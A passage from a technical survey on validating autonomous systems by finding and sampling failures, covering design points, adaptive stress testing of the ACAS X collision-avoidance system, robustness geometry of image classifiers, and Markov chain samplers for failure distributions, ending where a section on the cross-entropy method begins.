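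The design point is still useful. In low dimensions, the region around it often contributes a large share of the failure probability, as *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) points out. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* adds that the first-order method may also work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but gives no indication of how accurate its estimate is. A tester who knows only $\beta$ therefore cannot tell the case where the estimate was exact from those where it was wrong by a factor of five. Chiron calls this lack of an error measure the method's major weakness.

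Describing several failure modes takes several design points. Chiron describes a procedure by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian for finding them one after another. Once the search has found a design point, the engineer adds a smooth bulge to the robustness value around it, so that the neighbourhood counts as safe. The next search starts on the opposite side of the origin, and the bulge keeps it from returning to the same point. The engineer repeats this until the search returns only false design points created by the bulges.

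In the two-region example, this would find both the disc and the half-plane, a clear improvement on a single local search, but it would not give each region's share of the failures. The first-order estimates are 2.6% for the disc and 0.135% for the half-plane. They make failures in the disc look 19 times as common as failures in the half-plane, but the disc accounts for only 11% of failures.

Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, object that the design point lies on the boundary, so it describes how a system enters failure rather than its state after failing. They propose a *mean failure point* at the average depth of the failures. When the boundary is flat, this point lies in the direction of the design point, at a distance $\varphi(\beta)/\Phi(-\beta)$ from the origin, which for $\beta = 3$ is the 3.28 computed above.

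The mean failure point describes severity better, but it does not describe the typical run any better. In the 100-dimension example it is $(3.28, 0, \dots, 0)$, because the other 99 values are positive as often as negative and average to zero. Its length is still less than a third of a typical failure's. To see a typical failure, an engineer has to draw one from the failure distribution.

### Adaptive stress testing

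For a system that acts over many time steps, the most likely failure is a whole sequence of disturbances. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee and co-authors introduced in 2015, looks for this sequence by reinforcement learning. In the fuller account by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the problem is

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure,}$$

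where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time $t$. A learning program, the agent, takes the part of the environment. At each step it picks the next disturbance and receives a reward:

- $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ at every step before the last;
- a fixed bonus of zero or more if the run ends in failure;
- $-d$ if it ends without one, where $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came.

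Adding the log densities gives the logarithm of their product, so the agent receives the most reward for a likely sequence. If the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the agent first learns to reach failure and then to make the failure more likely. Unlike a search for the worst failure, this method gives the same bonus regardless of severity, whether the failure is a graze or a head-on collision.

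Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their rate. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft broke the 500- and 100-foot limits from the earlier example. They had the system only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) also notes that the simulator, which modeled sensors, aircraft and pilots, was complicated. So the agent chose seeds for the random number generator instead of setting each disturbance directly, and the simulator drew the pilots' commands from each seed. Replaying the same seeds always reproduced the same run.

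They chose the seeds with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which keeps a tree of the seeds tried and the total reward that followed each one. In every iteration, the search follows promising or rarely tried seeds to the edge of the tree, adds a new seed, and finishes the run with random ones. It then updates the rewards along the path and stores the best run so far. The method approaches the optimum as the number of iterations grows without limit, but they used 1,000 or 2,000 per encounter, so the best run found is not guaranteed to be the most likely failure.

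Near-collisions occurred in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were likely to lead to a near-collision and the agent then tried to cause one, so the 18% is not a failure probability. In two sets of several million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% and 0.036%.

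Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. In some, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the first instruction. In others, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it, or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. The researchers judged many of these runs to be very rare in operation. The sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than the disturbance model implied, because real pilots get an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

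The three-aircraft tests exposed a flaw in the design. Aircraft agree in pairs on which one climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. The engineers could identify the fault in the logic from this one example, even though the run was untypical.

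The results do not show how common each kind of failure is. The agent returned one run for each of the 100 starting positions, so the variety came from the positions and not from the search. Delecki and colleagues include adaptive stress testing in their objection to falsification methods.

### What a failure rate implies about distance

The most likely failure under normally distributed noise is also the nearest one. A tester who knows how much failure there is can draw firm conclusions about the distance to the nearest failure, but cannot reliably infer the amount of failure from that distance.

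Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked it out for image classifiers. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image and record the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the errors fill a half-space, as in the 100-dimension example, and the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

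$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% under noise gives $d \approx 2.33\sigma$. This distance does not depend on the number of pixels, but a noisy copy of an image with $n$ values lies about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from the original. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and $\sigma = 0.1$, noisy copies are about 5.54 from the original and the nearest error is about 0.23 from it. The 1% error rate therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the original than the noisy copies are.

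Neural networks are not linear, but the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* covers error regions of any shape. Take an error region with probability $\mu$ under the noise and add every point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The inequality guarantees that the enlarged region has a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

A half-space grows by exactly this amount, and no region of the same probability grows more slowly. When $\epsilon$ reaches $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the expression equals one half. So if a network errs on 1% of noisy copies, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, regardless of the network's internals. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises this distance only to $4.75\sigma$, which is 0.48 in the CIFAR-10 example and still far smaller than the noise.

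The theorem is about noisy copies, not the clean image at their centre. For example, in the system that fails when its noise reaches a length of 11.84, 0.5% of runs fail. A typical run is less than two units from failure, but the undisturbed run is 11.84 units away.

For the clean image, Ford and colleagues therefore had to rely on measurement. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error found by projected gradient search. Most images came close to the linear prediction. The network trained against attacks deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The search may have missed closer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits.

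The nearest failure and a common one can be different kinds of error, as one of their pictures shows. With noise of $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The linear formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that class found one at 0.189. A search for any error found one at 0.024, about an eighth as far away, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

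The converse fails because a failure region can be close and very small. Suppose a system with 100 standard normal disturbances fails only inside a ball of radius 0.5 centred at $(1.5, 0, \dots, 0)$. The nearest failure is at a distance of 1, a third of the distance when the system failed at $x_1 \ge 3$, but the ball is so small that its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A half-space starting at the same distance would give a failure rate of 16%, so a counterexample at distance 1 is compatible with either rate.

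A large distance to the nearest error can be informative if the tester has proved that no error is closer. By the same inequality, if more than half of the noisy copies are farther than $2.33\sigma$ from every error, the error rate must be below 1%.

Results from other settings are also a reason for caution about the link between errors and distance. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses adversarial examples that come only from the geometry of a problem and exist even for classifiers with no ordinary test error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) found that, on an artificial data set of spheres, only a lower error rate could make adversarial examples less frequent. It also notes that adversarial training on real images had increased robustness without reducing test error. Evidently, training could still move real networks' errors further away without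 reducing their number.

### When an attacker chooses the input

A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ is effectively zero if the disturbance is noise, but it offers no protection if someone chooses the disturbance. A tester who reports only this probability would declare the system safe in both cases. If the robustness value is the distance to the small ball, a gradient search that starts at the origin and takes steps of 0.1 reaches the ball in ten steps. The attacker can then reuse the input, publish it or sell it, and everyone who uses it later succeeds on the first try.

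Worst-case search also does not need a disturbance model, which is often the weakest part of a probability estimate. A single counterexample proves a safety claim false. If a tester can prove that a set $S$ contains no failures, the failure probability is zero under every distribution confined to $S$. An estimate of $P_F$ applies to only one distribution and may be wrong for next year's traffic or a different pilot.

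The argument is weaker against attackers with limited means. An attacker who cannot compute gradients and gets no useful feedback can only guess. If each guess is an independent draw from $p(x)$ and succeeds with probability $P_F$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - P_F)^n .$$

An attacker who guesses at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in 10,000 tries if the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per try, and a 0.001% chance if the rate is 10⁻⁹. The failure rate therefore matters a great deal against this attacker, as does any limit the operator sets on the number of tries. Attackers who learn from the system's responses can do better than guess. The probability calculated for random guessing is therefore a minimum for what a competent attacker can achieve with the same number of tries, and a low value doesn't show that the system is secure.

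No attacker chooses the disturbances that cause accidents, such as the gust that brings down an aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that in many domains a search can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the collision. A search for any failure, or for the worst one, will find this collision for every car, so the result doesn't help a designer improve the car.

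Guarding against such cases can also make a system less safe in other situations. ACAS X could intervene earlier to allow for a pilot suddenly turning towards another aircraft, but it would then issue more warnings in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the designer has to weigh the probabilities of the different scenarios, which requires knowing them.

A counterexample cannot show which of two systems is safer. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not TCAS, the older system it was to replace. They kept the ten best runs for each encounter and found 28 such near-collisions, from ten starting positions. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39, from 22 starting positions. Each system failed in some encounters where the other succeeded, so a critic of either could produce a counterexample. Large random simulations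 gave a clearer comparison. ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters, and roughly halved the number of alerts.

The right approach depends mainly on who or what selects the disturbance. People will look for inputs that make a login system or a content filter fail, so the effort needed to find one matters more than the share of random inputs that fail. For sensor noise and weather, that share determines how many aircraft are lost. A self-driving car faces both accidental disturbances, such as rain on its camera, and deliberate ones, such as a sticker that someone puts on a stop sign.

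### Between the average and the worst case

Some requirements fall between an average over all disturbances and a guarantee for every one. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ask a classifier to be right under most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. For an input $z$ and a random perturbation $\delta$, the requirement is

$$\Pr_{\delta}\bigl[\text{the classifier errs on } z + \delta\bigr] \le \tau ,$$

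where $\tau$ is a small tolerance such as 1%. With $\tau = 0$ the classifier may err only on perturbations that have probability zero, which is nearly the worst-case requirement.

The condition applies to each input separately, so it is stricter than a limit on the overall failure rate. Suppose a network fails on 10% of the perturbations of one image in ten and on none of the perturbations of the other images. Its overall failure rate is 1%, so it meets an overall limit of 1%. If the 1% limit applies to each image instead, one image in ten fails the test.

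Robey and colleagues proposed this because training against the worst perturbation can be overly conservative and make a network less accurate on ordinary images. Their training method concentrates on the riskier perturbations without searching for the worst one, and it needs considerably less computation than adversarial training. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

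Theoretical results also favour the relaxed requirement. In certain high-dimensional settings, a classifier that meets it can be as accurate on unperturbed data as the best possible classifier, whereas one that must resist every perturbation cannot. Meeting the relaxed requirement takes the same number of training examples as ordinary training, while adversarial training can require arbitrarily many. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the framework and these results in a chapter based on the 2022 paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

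The relaxed requirement suits accidental failures better than attacks. If the perturbations are normally distributed and a network only just meets a tolerance of 1%, the isoperimetric inequality still places an error within $2.33\sigma$ of at least half of the perturbed images, and an attacker needs only one of those errors. The tolerance also has to match how often people use the system, because a device that makes a thousand decisions a day could err ten times a day and still meet the 1% tolerance.

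Neither this requirement nor the failure probability accounts for severity. Broccardo and Royset argue that a structure that bends visibly before it gives way is not equivalent to one that snaps, even if both fail equally often. They distinguish the two with the *buffered failure probability*. This is the probability of a group made up of all failures, whose average robustness value is negative, and enough of the nearest misses to bring the group's average to zero. Deep failures need more near misses to balance them, so they raise the buffered failure probability more than shallow ones do.

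In the example where the system fails at $x_1 \ge 3$, let the robustness value be $3 - x_1$. The group then consists of all runs with $x_1$ above about 2.69, because the average $x_1$ of those runs is 3. Its probability is 3.5×10⁻³, about 2.6 times the ordinary failure probability. This probability takes severity into account without depending on a single extreme run, but like the worst failure, it changes with the severity scale.

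## Sampling the failure distribution with Markov chains

Local search returns a single counterexample. To get more, Dawson and Fan proposed in 2023 to replace the optimizer with a sampler that uses the same gradients, and Delecki and colleagues made a similar proposal that year. Both use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that compares the density of the distribution it samples, the *target*, at two points. The comparison is a ratio, so the unknown failure probability $P_F$ cancels out.

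### Giving the target a slope

The exact failure distribution is a poor target for a walk that follows gradients. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(x \mid F) = \log p(x) + \log \mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \le 0] - \log P_F .$$

At a safe disturbance the middle term is minus infinity, so there is no gradient to follow towards a failure. At a failing disturbance the middle term is zero, so only the gradient of $\log p(x)$ remains. For standard normal disturbances this gradient is $-x$, which points back towards the origin and usually out of the failure region.

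Delecki and colleagues put a slope on the safe side. They measure a distance to failure $\Delta(x)$, which is zero for every failing run, and penalize it with a normal density of small variance $\epsilon$:

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta(x)^2}{2\epsilon}\right).$$

Inside the failure region the extra factor is 1, so failures keep their correct proportions. The target also includes near misses, but the tester can discard them. Values of $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1 were found to work well.

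Dawson and Fan use a cost $J(x)$ that is high when a run goes badly, and sample from

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{J(x)} .$$

This target gives more weight to disturbances that are likely and to those that do a lot of damage. An engineer may well want both, but the target is not the failure distribution, and it changes when the cost is rescaled. In the F-16 problem, the main part of the cost is the shortfall below 200 feet, divided by 10. A run where this part equals 15 has its density multiplied by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. Dividing by 20 instead would reduce the factor for the same run to about 1,800.

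In *RADIUM*, Dawson and colleagues added a failure threshold $J^*$:

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-[J^* - J(x)]_+} .$$

The bracket $[z]_+$ is the exponential linear unit, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and $e^z - 1$ when $z$ is negative. It never falls below −1, so extra severity can raise the weight of a failing run by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7.

The half-plane from the two-region example shows how much these choices matter. Let the system fail only when $x_1 \ge 3$, with $\rho = 3 - x_1$ and $J = -\rho$. Dawson and Fan's target is then a standard normal density shifted to mean $c$, because it is proportional to the standard normal density times $e^{c x_1}$. The table shows what a perfect sampler would return for each target, first with $\rho$ as defined and then with $\rho$ multiplied by 10.

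| Target | Samples that fail | Average $x_1$ of the failures | Samples that fail, $\rho$ × 10 | Average $x_1$ of the failures, $\rho$ × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact failure distribution | 100% | 3.28 | 100% | 3.28 |
| Delecki and colleagues, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 25% | 3.28 | 88% | 3.28 |
| Dawson and Fan | 2.3% | 3.37 | Nearly 100% | 10.0 |
| Dawson and colleagues | 2.1% | 3.33 | 83% | 3.33 |

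With Dawson and Fan's target, the scale that makes almost every sample fail also pushes the samples to $x_1 \approx 10$, where real failures practically never occur. The other two targets also produce more failures at larger scales, but those failures stay close to the real ones.

### Three ways to walk

*Random-walk Metropolis* needs no gradient. From the current point $x$, it adds random noise to get a proposal $x'$ and accepts this with probability

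$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)}\right\}.$$

If the chain rejects the proposal, it stays at $x$ and counts that point again. Suppose point A has four times the density of point B. The chain accepts every proposed move from B to A but only a quarter of those from A to B, so in the long run it spends four times as long at A.

The *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA) takes a gradient step before it adds the noise:

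$$x' = x + \tau\,\nabla \log \pi(x) + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\tau I).$$

The gradient makes some moves easier to propose than their reversals, and the acceptance rule has to correct for this:

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}, \qquad q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x - \tau \nabla \log \pi(x)\rVert^2}{4\tau}\right).$$

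Here is one step for the half-plane, using only the first coordinate and Delecki and colleagues' target with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

1. The chain is at 2.5, a safe point, and the step size is $\tau = 0.05$.
2. The gradient is $-2.5 + 0.5/0.1 = 2.5$, which moves the chain by 0.125 towards failure.
3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Say the draw is 0.475, which gives a proposal of 3.1, a failure.
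4. The target's density at 3.1 is 0.65 times its density at 2.5.
5. At 3.1 the gradient is −3.1, so a return to 2.5 would need noise of −0.445. Such a draw is 1.15 times as likely as the draw of 0.475.
6. The acceptance probability is $0.65 \times 1.15 \approx 0.75$. The computer draws a uniform random number and moves the chain to 3.1 if the number is below 0.75.

Without steps 3 to 6, this would be ordinary gradient search. The noise keeps the chain from settling at the peak, and the accept-reject step makes it visit regions in proportion to their probability under the target distribution. The accept-reject step also protects the chain against bad gradients. In tasks with cameras, Dawson and colleagues credit it with rejecting large steps caused by poorly conditioned gradients.

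*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which Delecki and colleagues use, makes longer moves. It treats $U(x) = -\log \pi(x)$ as the height of a landscape and the current point as a ball on it. The ball gets a random push $v$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and rolls for a number of small steps of size $h$:

$$v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + h\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{h}{2}\nabla U(x).$$

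The total energy is $H = U(x) + \lVert v \rVert^2/2$. Exact motion would conserve it, but simulating the motion in finite steps does not. To correct for this, the chain accepts the end point with probability $\min\{1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}}\}$. Then it draws a new push. The experiments use a variant called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which sets the path length automatically by stopping once the ball begins to turn back.

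Gradients matter more as the number of disturbances grows. Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon (2025), in *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions*, explain that a random walk in $d$ dimensions must shrink its steps in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and works best when it accepts about 23% of its proposals. For a class of smooth targets with a single peak, *Nonconvex sampling with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (2019) proves that MALA needs on the order of $d^{7/6}$ gradient evaluations from a good starting distribution. The best earlier bound for the random walk was about $d^{2.5}$ function evaluations. Both bounds are upper limits, so their ratio isn't the actual difference in speed, and neither applies to targets with several separate peaks.

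### Getting from one failure mode to another

To move between two failure modes, a chain has to cross a valley of safe disturbances, where the target's density is low. Łatuszyński and colleagues explain why small steps rarely get it across. With symmetric proposals, the chain always accepts a move to higher density but may reject a move to lower density. Crossing therefore takes a long run of unlikely acceptances, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the depth of the valley.

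HMC has the same problem. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of the method, notes that because energy is conserved, the sampler can't reach a mode behind a barrier higher than its available kinetic energy. In the two-region example, with Delecki and colleagues' target and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $U$ is about 27 units higher at the lowest pass between the half-plane and the disc than at the half-plane's density peak. A sampler starting at that peak would need to draw a momentum more than seven standard deviations towards the disc, which happens about once in seven trillion draws. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026) adds that gradient-based methods have particular trouble moving between modes, because the local gradient tends to push the sampler back into the basin it is leaving.

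A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the barrier. At $\epsilon = 1$ the barrier is only about one unit high and the ball crosses it easily, but fewer than 2% of the samples are failures.

Both 2023 papers run several chains in parallel from different starting points. This helps find the modes but doesn't measure what share of the failures each one contains. In the two-region example, about two-thirds of the chains would go to the disc and stay there, as with restarts of a gradient search, even though the disc has only 11% of the failures. Running each chain for a million steps wouldn't change this split, because it depends only on where the chains started.

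No local rule can correct this. If the density were multiplied by a thousand everywhere in the disc, every gradient of $\log \pi$ and every ratio $\pi(x')/\pi(x)$ within the disc would stay the same, so a chain there would behave exactly as before. A chain's samples can show the relative size of two modes only if the chain moves between them.

**Tempering.** Dawson and Fan and Dawson and colleagues both offer a schedule that introduces the cost gradually:

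$$\pi_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda J(x)}, \qquad \lambda \text{ rising from 0 to 1.}$$

In *RADIUM*, the thresholded cost replaces $J$. At $\lambda = 0$ the target is the disturbance model, which usually has one peak and is easy to explore. As $\lambda$ rises, the valleys between peaks deepen and chains cross them less often, until each chain stays at one peak. The final split of chains among the peaks therefore reflects the target at the value of $\lambda$ where crossings stopped, not the target at $\lambda = 1$. The *RADIUM* schedule, $\lambda = 1 - e^{-5i/N}$ in round $i$ of $N$, reaches 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds and 0.92 at halfway, so most rounds run with the valleys nearly at full depth.

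*Parallel tempering*, one of the older methods that Łatuszyński and colleagues review, can get the split right. It runs chains at several values of $\lambda$ at once and lets them exchange positions. For chains at $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$, the exchange has probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)(J(x_j) - J(x_i))}\right\}.$$

The chain at $\lambda = 1$ can then reach a distant mode by swapping states with a chain that still moves freely between modes. The $\lambda = 1$ chain samples the modes in the right proportions if these swaps happen often enough.

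Dawson and Fan report that none of their problems needed tempering to converge. But their convergence curves track how well the best redesigned system performs on 100 random test cases. A redesign can perform well even if the share of chains in each failure mode is wrong, so the curves can't show whether those shares were right.

*A Framework for Adaptive MCMC Targeting Multimodal Distributions* (2018) describes a method that first searches for the modes and then proposes direct jumps between them. The accept-reject rule compares the densities at both ends of a jump, so the chain can be used to estimate how much probability each mode holds. But a jump has to land where the mode's probability lies, which requires a good approximation of the mode's shape. If the mode is a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions and the jump proposals have 10% too much variance, the number of steps needed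 grows in proportion to $1.1^{d/2}$, according to a formula from Łatuszyński and colleagues. This factor is 1.3 for the five disturbances in the F-16 problem, 117 for 100 disturbances, and 7×10²⁴ for the 1,200 noise values in the autopilot test.

*Sampling the Funnel* reaches a similar conclusion about tempering and several newer remedies, all of which require either prior knowledge of the modes or a separate training stage.

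### What the convergence theorem covers

Dawson and Fan support their method with a theorem. With a suitable step size, each round of MALA comes within an error $\delta$ of its target after at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(d^2 \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. Doubling the number of disturbances would roughly quadruple the work, which is very good for sampling. The tilde normally hides logarithmic factors, but here it also hides factors that don't depend on $d$. The full bound in the appendix has the form

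$$e^{40LR^2}\; C\,\sqrt{d\,\bigl(\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta} + d\ln\kappa\bigr)^{3}}\,,$$

where $\kappa = L/(m-L)$ and $C$ depends only on $L$ and $m$.

$L$ limits how sharply the cost can curve. $R$ is the radius of a ball outside which $\log p(x)$ curves downwards by at least $m$ in every direction, so it can have several peaks only because of its shape inside the ball. $R$ appears squared in an exponent, so with $L = 1$ the first factor rises from 2×10¹⁷ at $R = 1$ to about 10¹⁵⁶ at $R = 3$.

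Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018) give this bound in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* and say that the number of steps is polynomial in $d$ when $LR^2$ grows no faster than $\log d$. A ball that contains typical disturbances is much larger than this condition allows. For standard normal disturbances, its radius is about $\sqrt{d}$, so the exponent becomes $40Ld$ and the bound grows exponentially with the number of disturbances.

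Dawson and Fan also require $m > L$, which removes the hard cases when the disturbances are normally distributed. The logarithm of a normal density curves downwards by at least $m$ everywhere, and adding the cost term can reduce this curvature by at most $L$. The logarithm of the target therefore still curves downwards everywhere, so the target has a single peak. *RADIUM* includes the same theorem with the same condition.

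The paper's F-16 problem appears to violate the condition by a wide margin. The starting altitude has a standard deviation of 200 feet, so $m$ is at most $1/200^2$, or 0.000025. If starting one foot higher keeps the aircraft about one foot higher throughout, the altitude term in the cost has a curvature of up to about 0.1 near the 200-foot threshold. The sampler may still work well on this problem, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

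Ma and colleagues give a good argument for sampling. They construct functions whose minimum lies in one of exponentially many small pockets, and prove that any optimizer using function values and derivatives needs exponentially many steps to find it. A sampler can miss the pocket and still produce nearly correct samples, because the pocket contains so little probability. They show that this advantage disappears when the function is multiplied by a large factor to turn the sampler into an optimizer. Scaling up the cost in Dawson and Fan's target has the same effect. It makes more of the samples fail, but it also raises $L$ and deepens the valleys.

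They also note that under their basic assumptions the region with several peaks contains little probability in high dimensions, so their theorem mostly describes targets where missing a peak hardly matters. A variant of the assumptions removes this limitation and still gives polynomial time, but the factor exponential in $LR^2$ remains.

### The 2023 experiments

Delecki and colleagues tested HMC on three simulated systems. They compared it with plain Monte Carlo, which draws runs from $p(x)$, and with Particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that uses no gradients.

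In the first, a neural network keeps a pendulum upright while random torques push it for five seconds. A failure occurs when the pendulum leans more than 0.5 radians, because the motor is then too weak to bring it back. In the second, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. The disturbances are the pedestrian's accelerations and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian, and a failure is a collision. In the third, a lunar lander estimates its state from noisy measurements and fails if it touches down faster than 6 metres per second. Each noisy measurement also affects the lander's later estimates, so the researchers differentiated through the whole run.

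They used 10, 20 and 30 chains respectively, each with 1,000 samples.

| System | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage | Failures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | HMC | 98% | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 0.00021 | 0.0011 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.3% | 0.024 | 1.2 |
| Crossing | HMC | 78% | 0.020 | 7.8 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 17% | 0.00001 | 0.0065 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.05% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.85 |
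| Lander | HMC | 16% | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.024% | 0.0032 | 0.000033 |
| | Monte Carlo | 0.003% | 0.000015 | 0.17 |

HMC produces failures more efficiently than plain Monte Carlo, even after accounting for the computation needed for gradients. It found them about seven times as fast for the pendulum, nine times as fast at the crossing and 2.4 times as fast for the lander.

It also found failures that the other methods missed. The pendulum fell in both directions. It tended to fall directly on the negative side, while some falls on the positive side began with a hesitation. At the crossing, the baselines found only collisions caused by sensor noise. HMC also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, including extreme cases where the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. In the lander's most likely failure, the altimeter first reads slightly too low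 and then too high at a critical moment, so the lander doesn't increase its thrust in time.

To measure coverage, Delecki and colleagues lay a grid over the disturbances and calculate the distance from each grid point to the nearest sampled failure. A set of failures scores well if it is large and widely spread. For the pendulum, HMC had about 9,800 failures and plain Monte Carlo about 30, which explains part of the difference between their scores of 0.75 and 0.024. Coverage doesn't measure proportions, so a sampler that put two-thirds of its failures in a mode with a true share of 11% could score as well as one that got the shares right.

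The pendulum results suggest that the shares were wrong. Plain Monte Carlo is slow, but the failures it finds are exact draws from the failure distribution. Their log-likelihood averaged −18.4, with a spread of about 3, while the HMC failures averaged −24.7. With 30 exact draws, chance would move the average by about half a unit, so chance can't explain a gap of six. Delecki and colleagues report averages of −28.1 for HMC falls on the positive side and −17.4 for those on the negative side. About two-thirds of the HMC falls must therefore have been on the positive side, roughly what seven stuck chains out of ten would produce. If the exact draws had the same two averages, only about one in ten of them were on the positive side. This is a rough calculation from summary figures, but it points to the error expected from parallel chains.

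The lander had several isolated failure modes, so a separate optimizer supplied the starting point for each chain. If the chains then stayed in their modes, the number of chains in each mode reflected how many starting points the optimizer had placed there.

The missing failure modes at the crossing are also hard to interpret, because plain Monte Carlo produced only about ten collisions there in 20,000 runs. Ten exact draws from the failure distribution are more likely than not to miss any given mode that causes less than about 6.7% of failures. The pedestrian modes could therefore be missing because they are rare, but we can't tell how rare from HMC's samples alone.

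Dawson and Fan instead compared the costs of the failures that each method predicted with the costs in 100,000 random runs, mainly to judge their redesigned systems. For a single design they kept only five or ten predicted failures. Ten exact draws from the target would miss a mode with 11% of the probability about 31% of the time. In three of the five problems they also ended with 5 to 25 rounds of plain gradient descent, which they call quenching. This improved the final solutions, and they saw no loss of diversity, but points moved to nearby peaks are no longer samples from the target.

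A later paper, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), proposes measures closer to what is missing. It compares generated failures with failures from plain Monte Carlo, and scores separately how well the generated failures match the most common ones and how much of the full variety they include.

### Samplers since 2025

Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, generate failures by running random-walk Metropolis on the exact failure distribution, without smoothing it. This lets them treat the simulator as a black box. Every sample is a failure because the walk rejects any proposal that doesn't fail. The walk has to start from a failing run, which adaptive stress testing finds by searching for the most likely failure. Their second algorithm, which estimates the failure probability, smooths the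 target by distance to failure.

In high dimensions, this start doesn't necessarily place the chain in the region of highest probability or spare it the usual period of convergence, although they expect it to do both. In the example with 100 disturbances, the most likely failure has a length of 3 and typical failures have a length of about 10.5, so the chain still has far to move. Their pseudocode also draws each step from $p(x)$ itself, which in that example makes the steps so large that the chain would accept fewer than one proposal in 10¹⁴. Smaller steps would fix the low acceptance rate. Neither this start nor smaller steps would help a single chain reach a separate failure mode, although a learned policy that leads to several modes could provide several starting points.

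Other recent methods move a group of samples jointly. *Fail2Progress* (2025) uses Stein variational inference to generate simulated training data related to a real robot's failures. Each sample follows a gradient averaged over its neighbours, and a repulsion term pushes nearby samples apart so that they don't all gather at one peak. The repulsion weakens with distance, so how many samples end up at each of two distant modes can still depend on where they started. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) combines a diffusion model with the exponential weighting behind Dawson and Fan's target, but it is designed for falsification.

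## Training a generative model to produce failures

Parallel Markov chains can get the shares of the failure modes wrong because each sample starts from the one before it. A *generative model*, a program that learns from examples to produce new ones, draws each sample independently. If a tester can train one whose samples follow the failure distribution, no chain has to pass through safe cases to get from one failure mode to another, and each further failure takes one pass through the model and one run to confirm it. But a tester who needs such a model usually has few or no failures to train it on. Most methods therefore alternate between sampling and training, starting from the disturbance model and moving towards failure in stages.

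### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* uses a simple distribution $q(x)$, such as a normal distribution with adjustable mean and variance.

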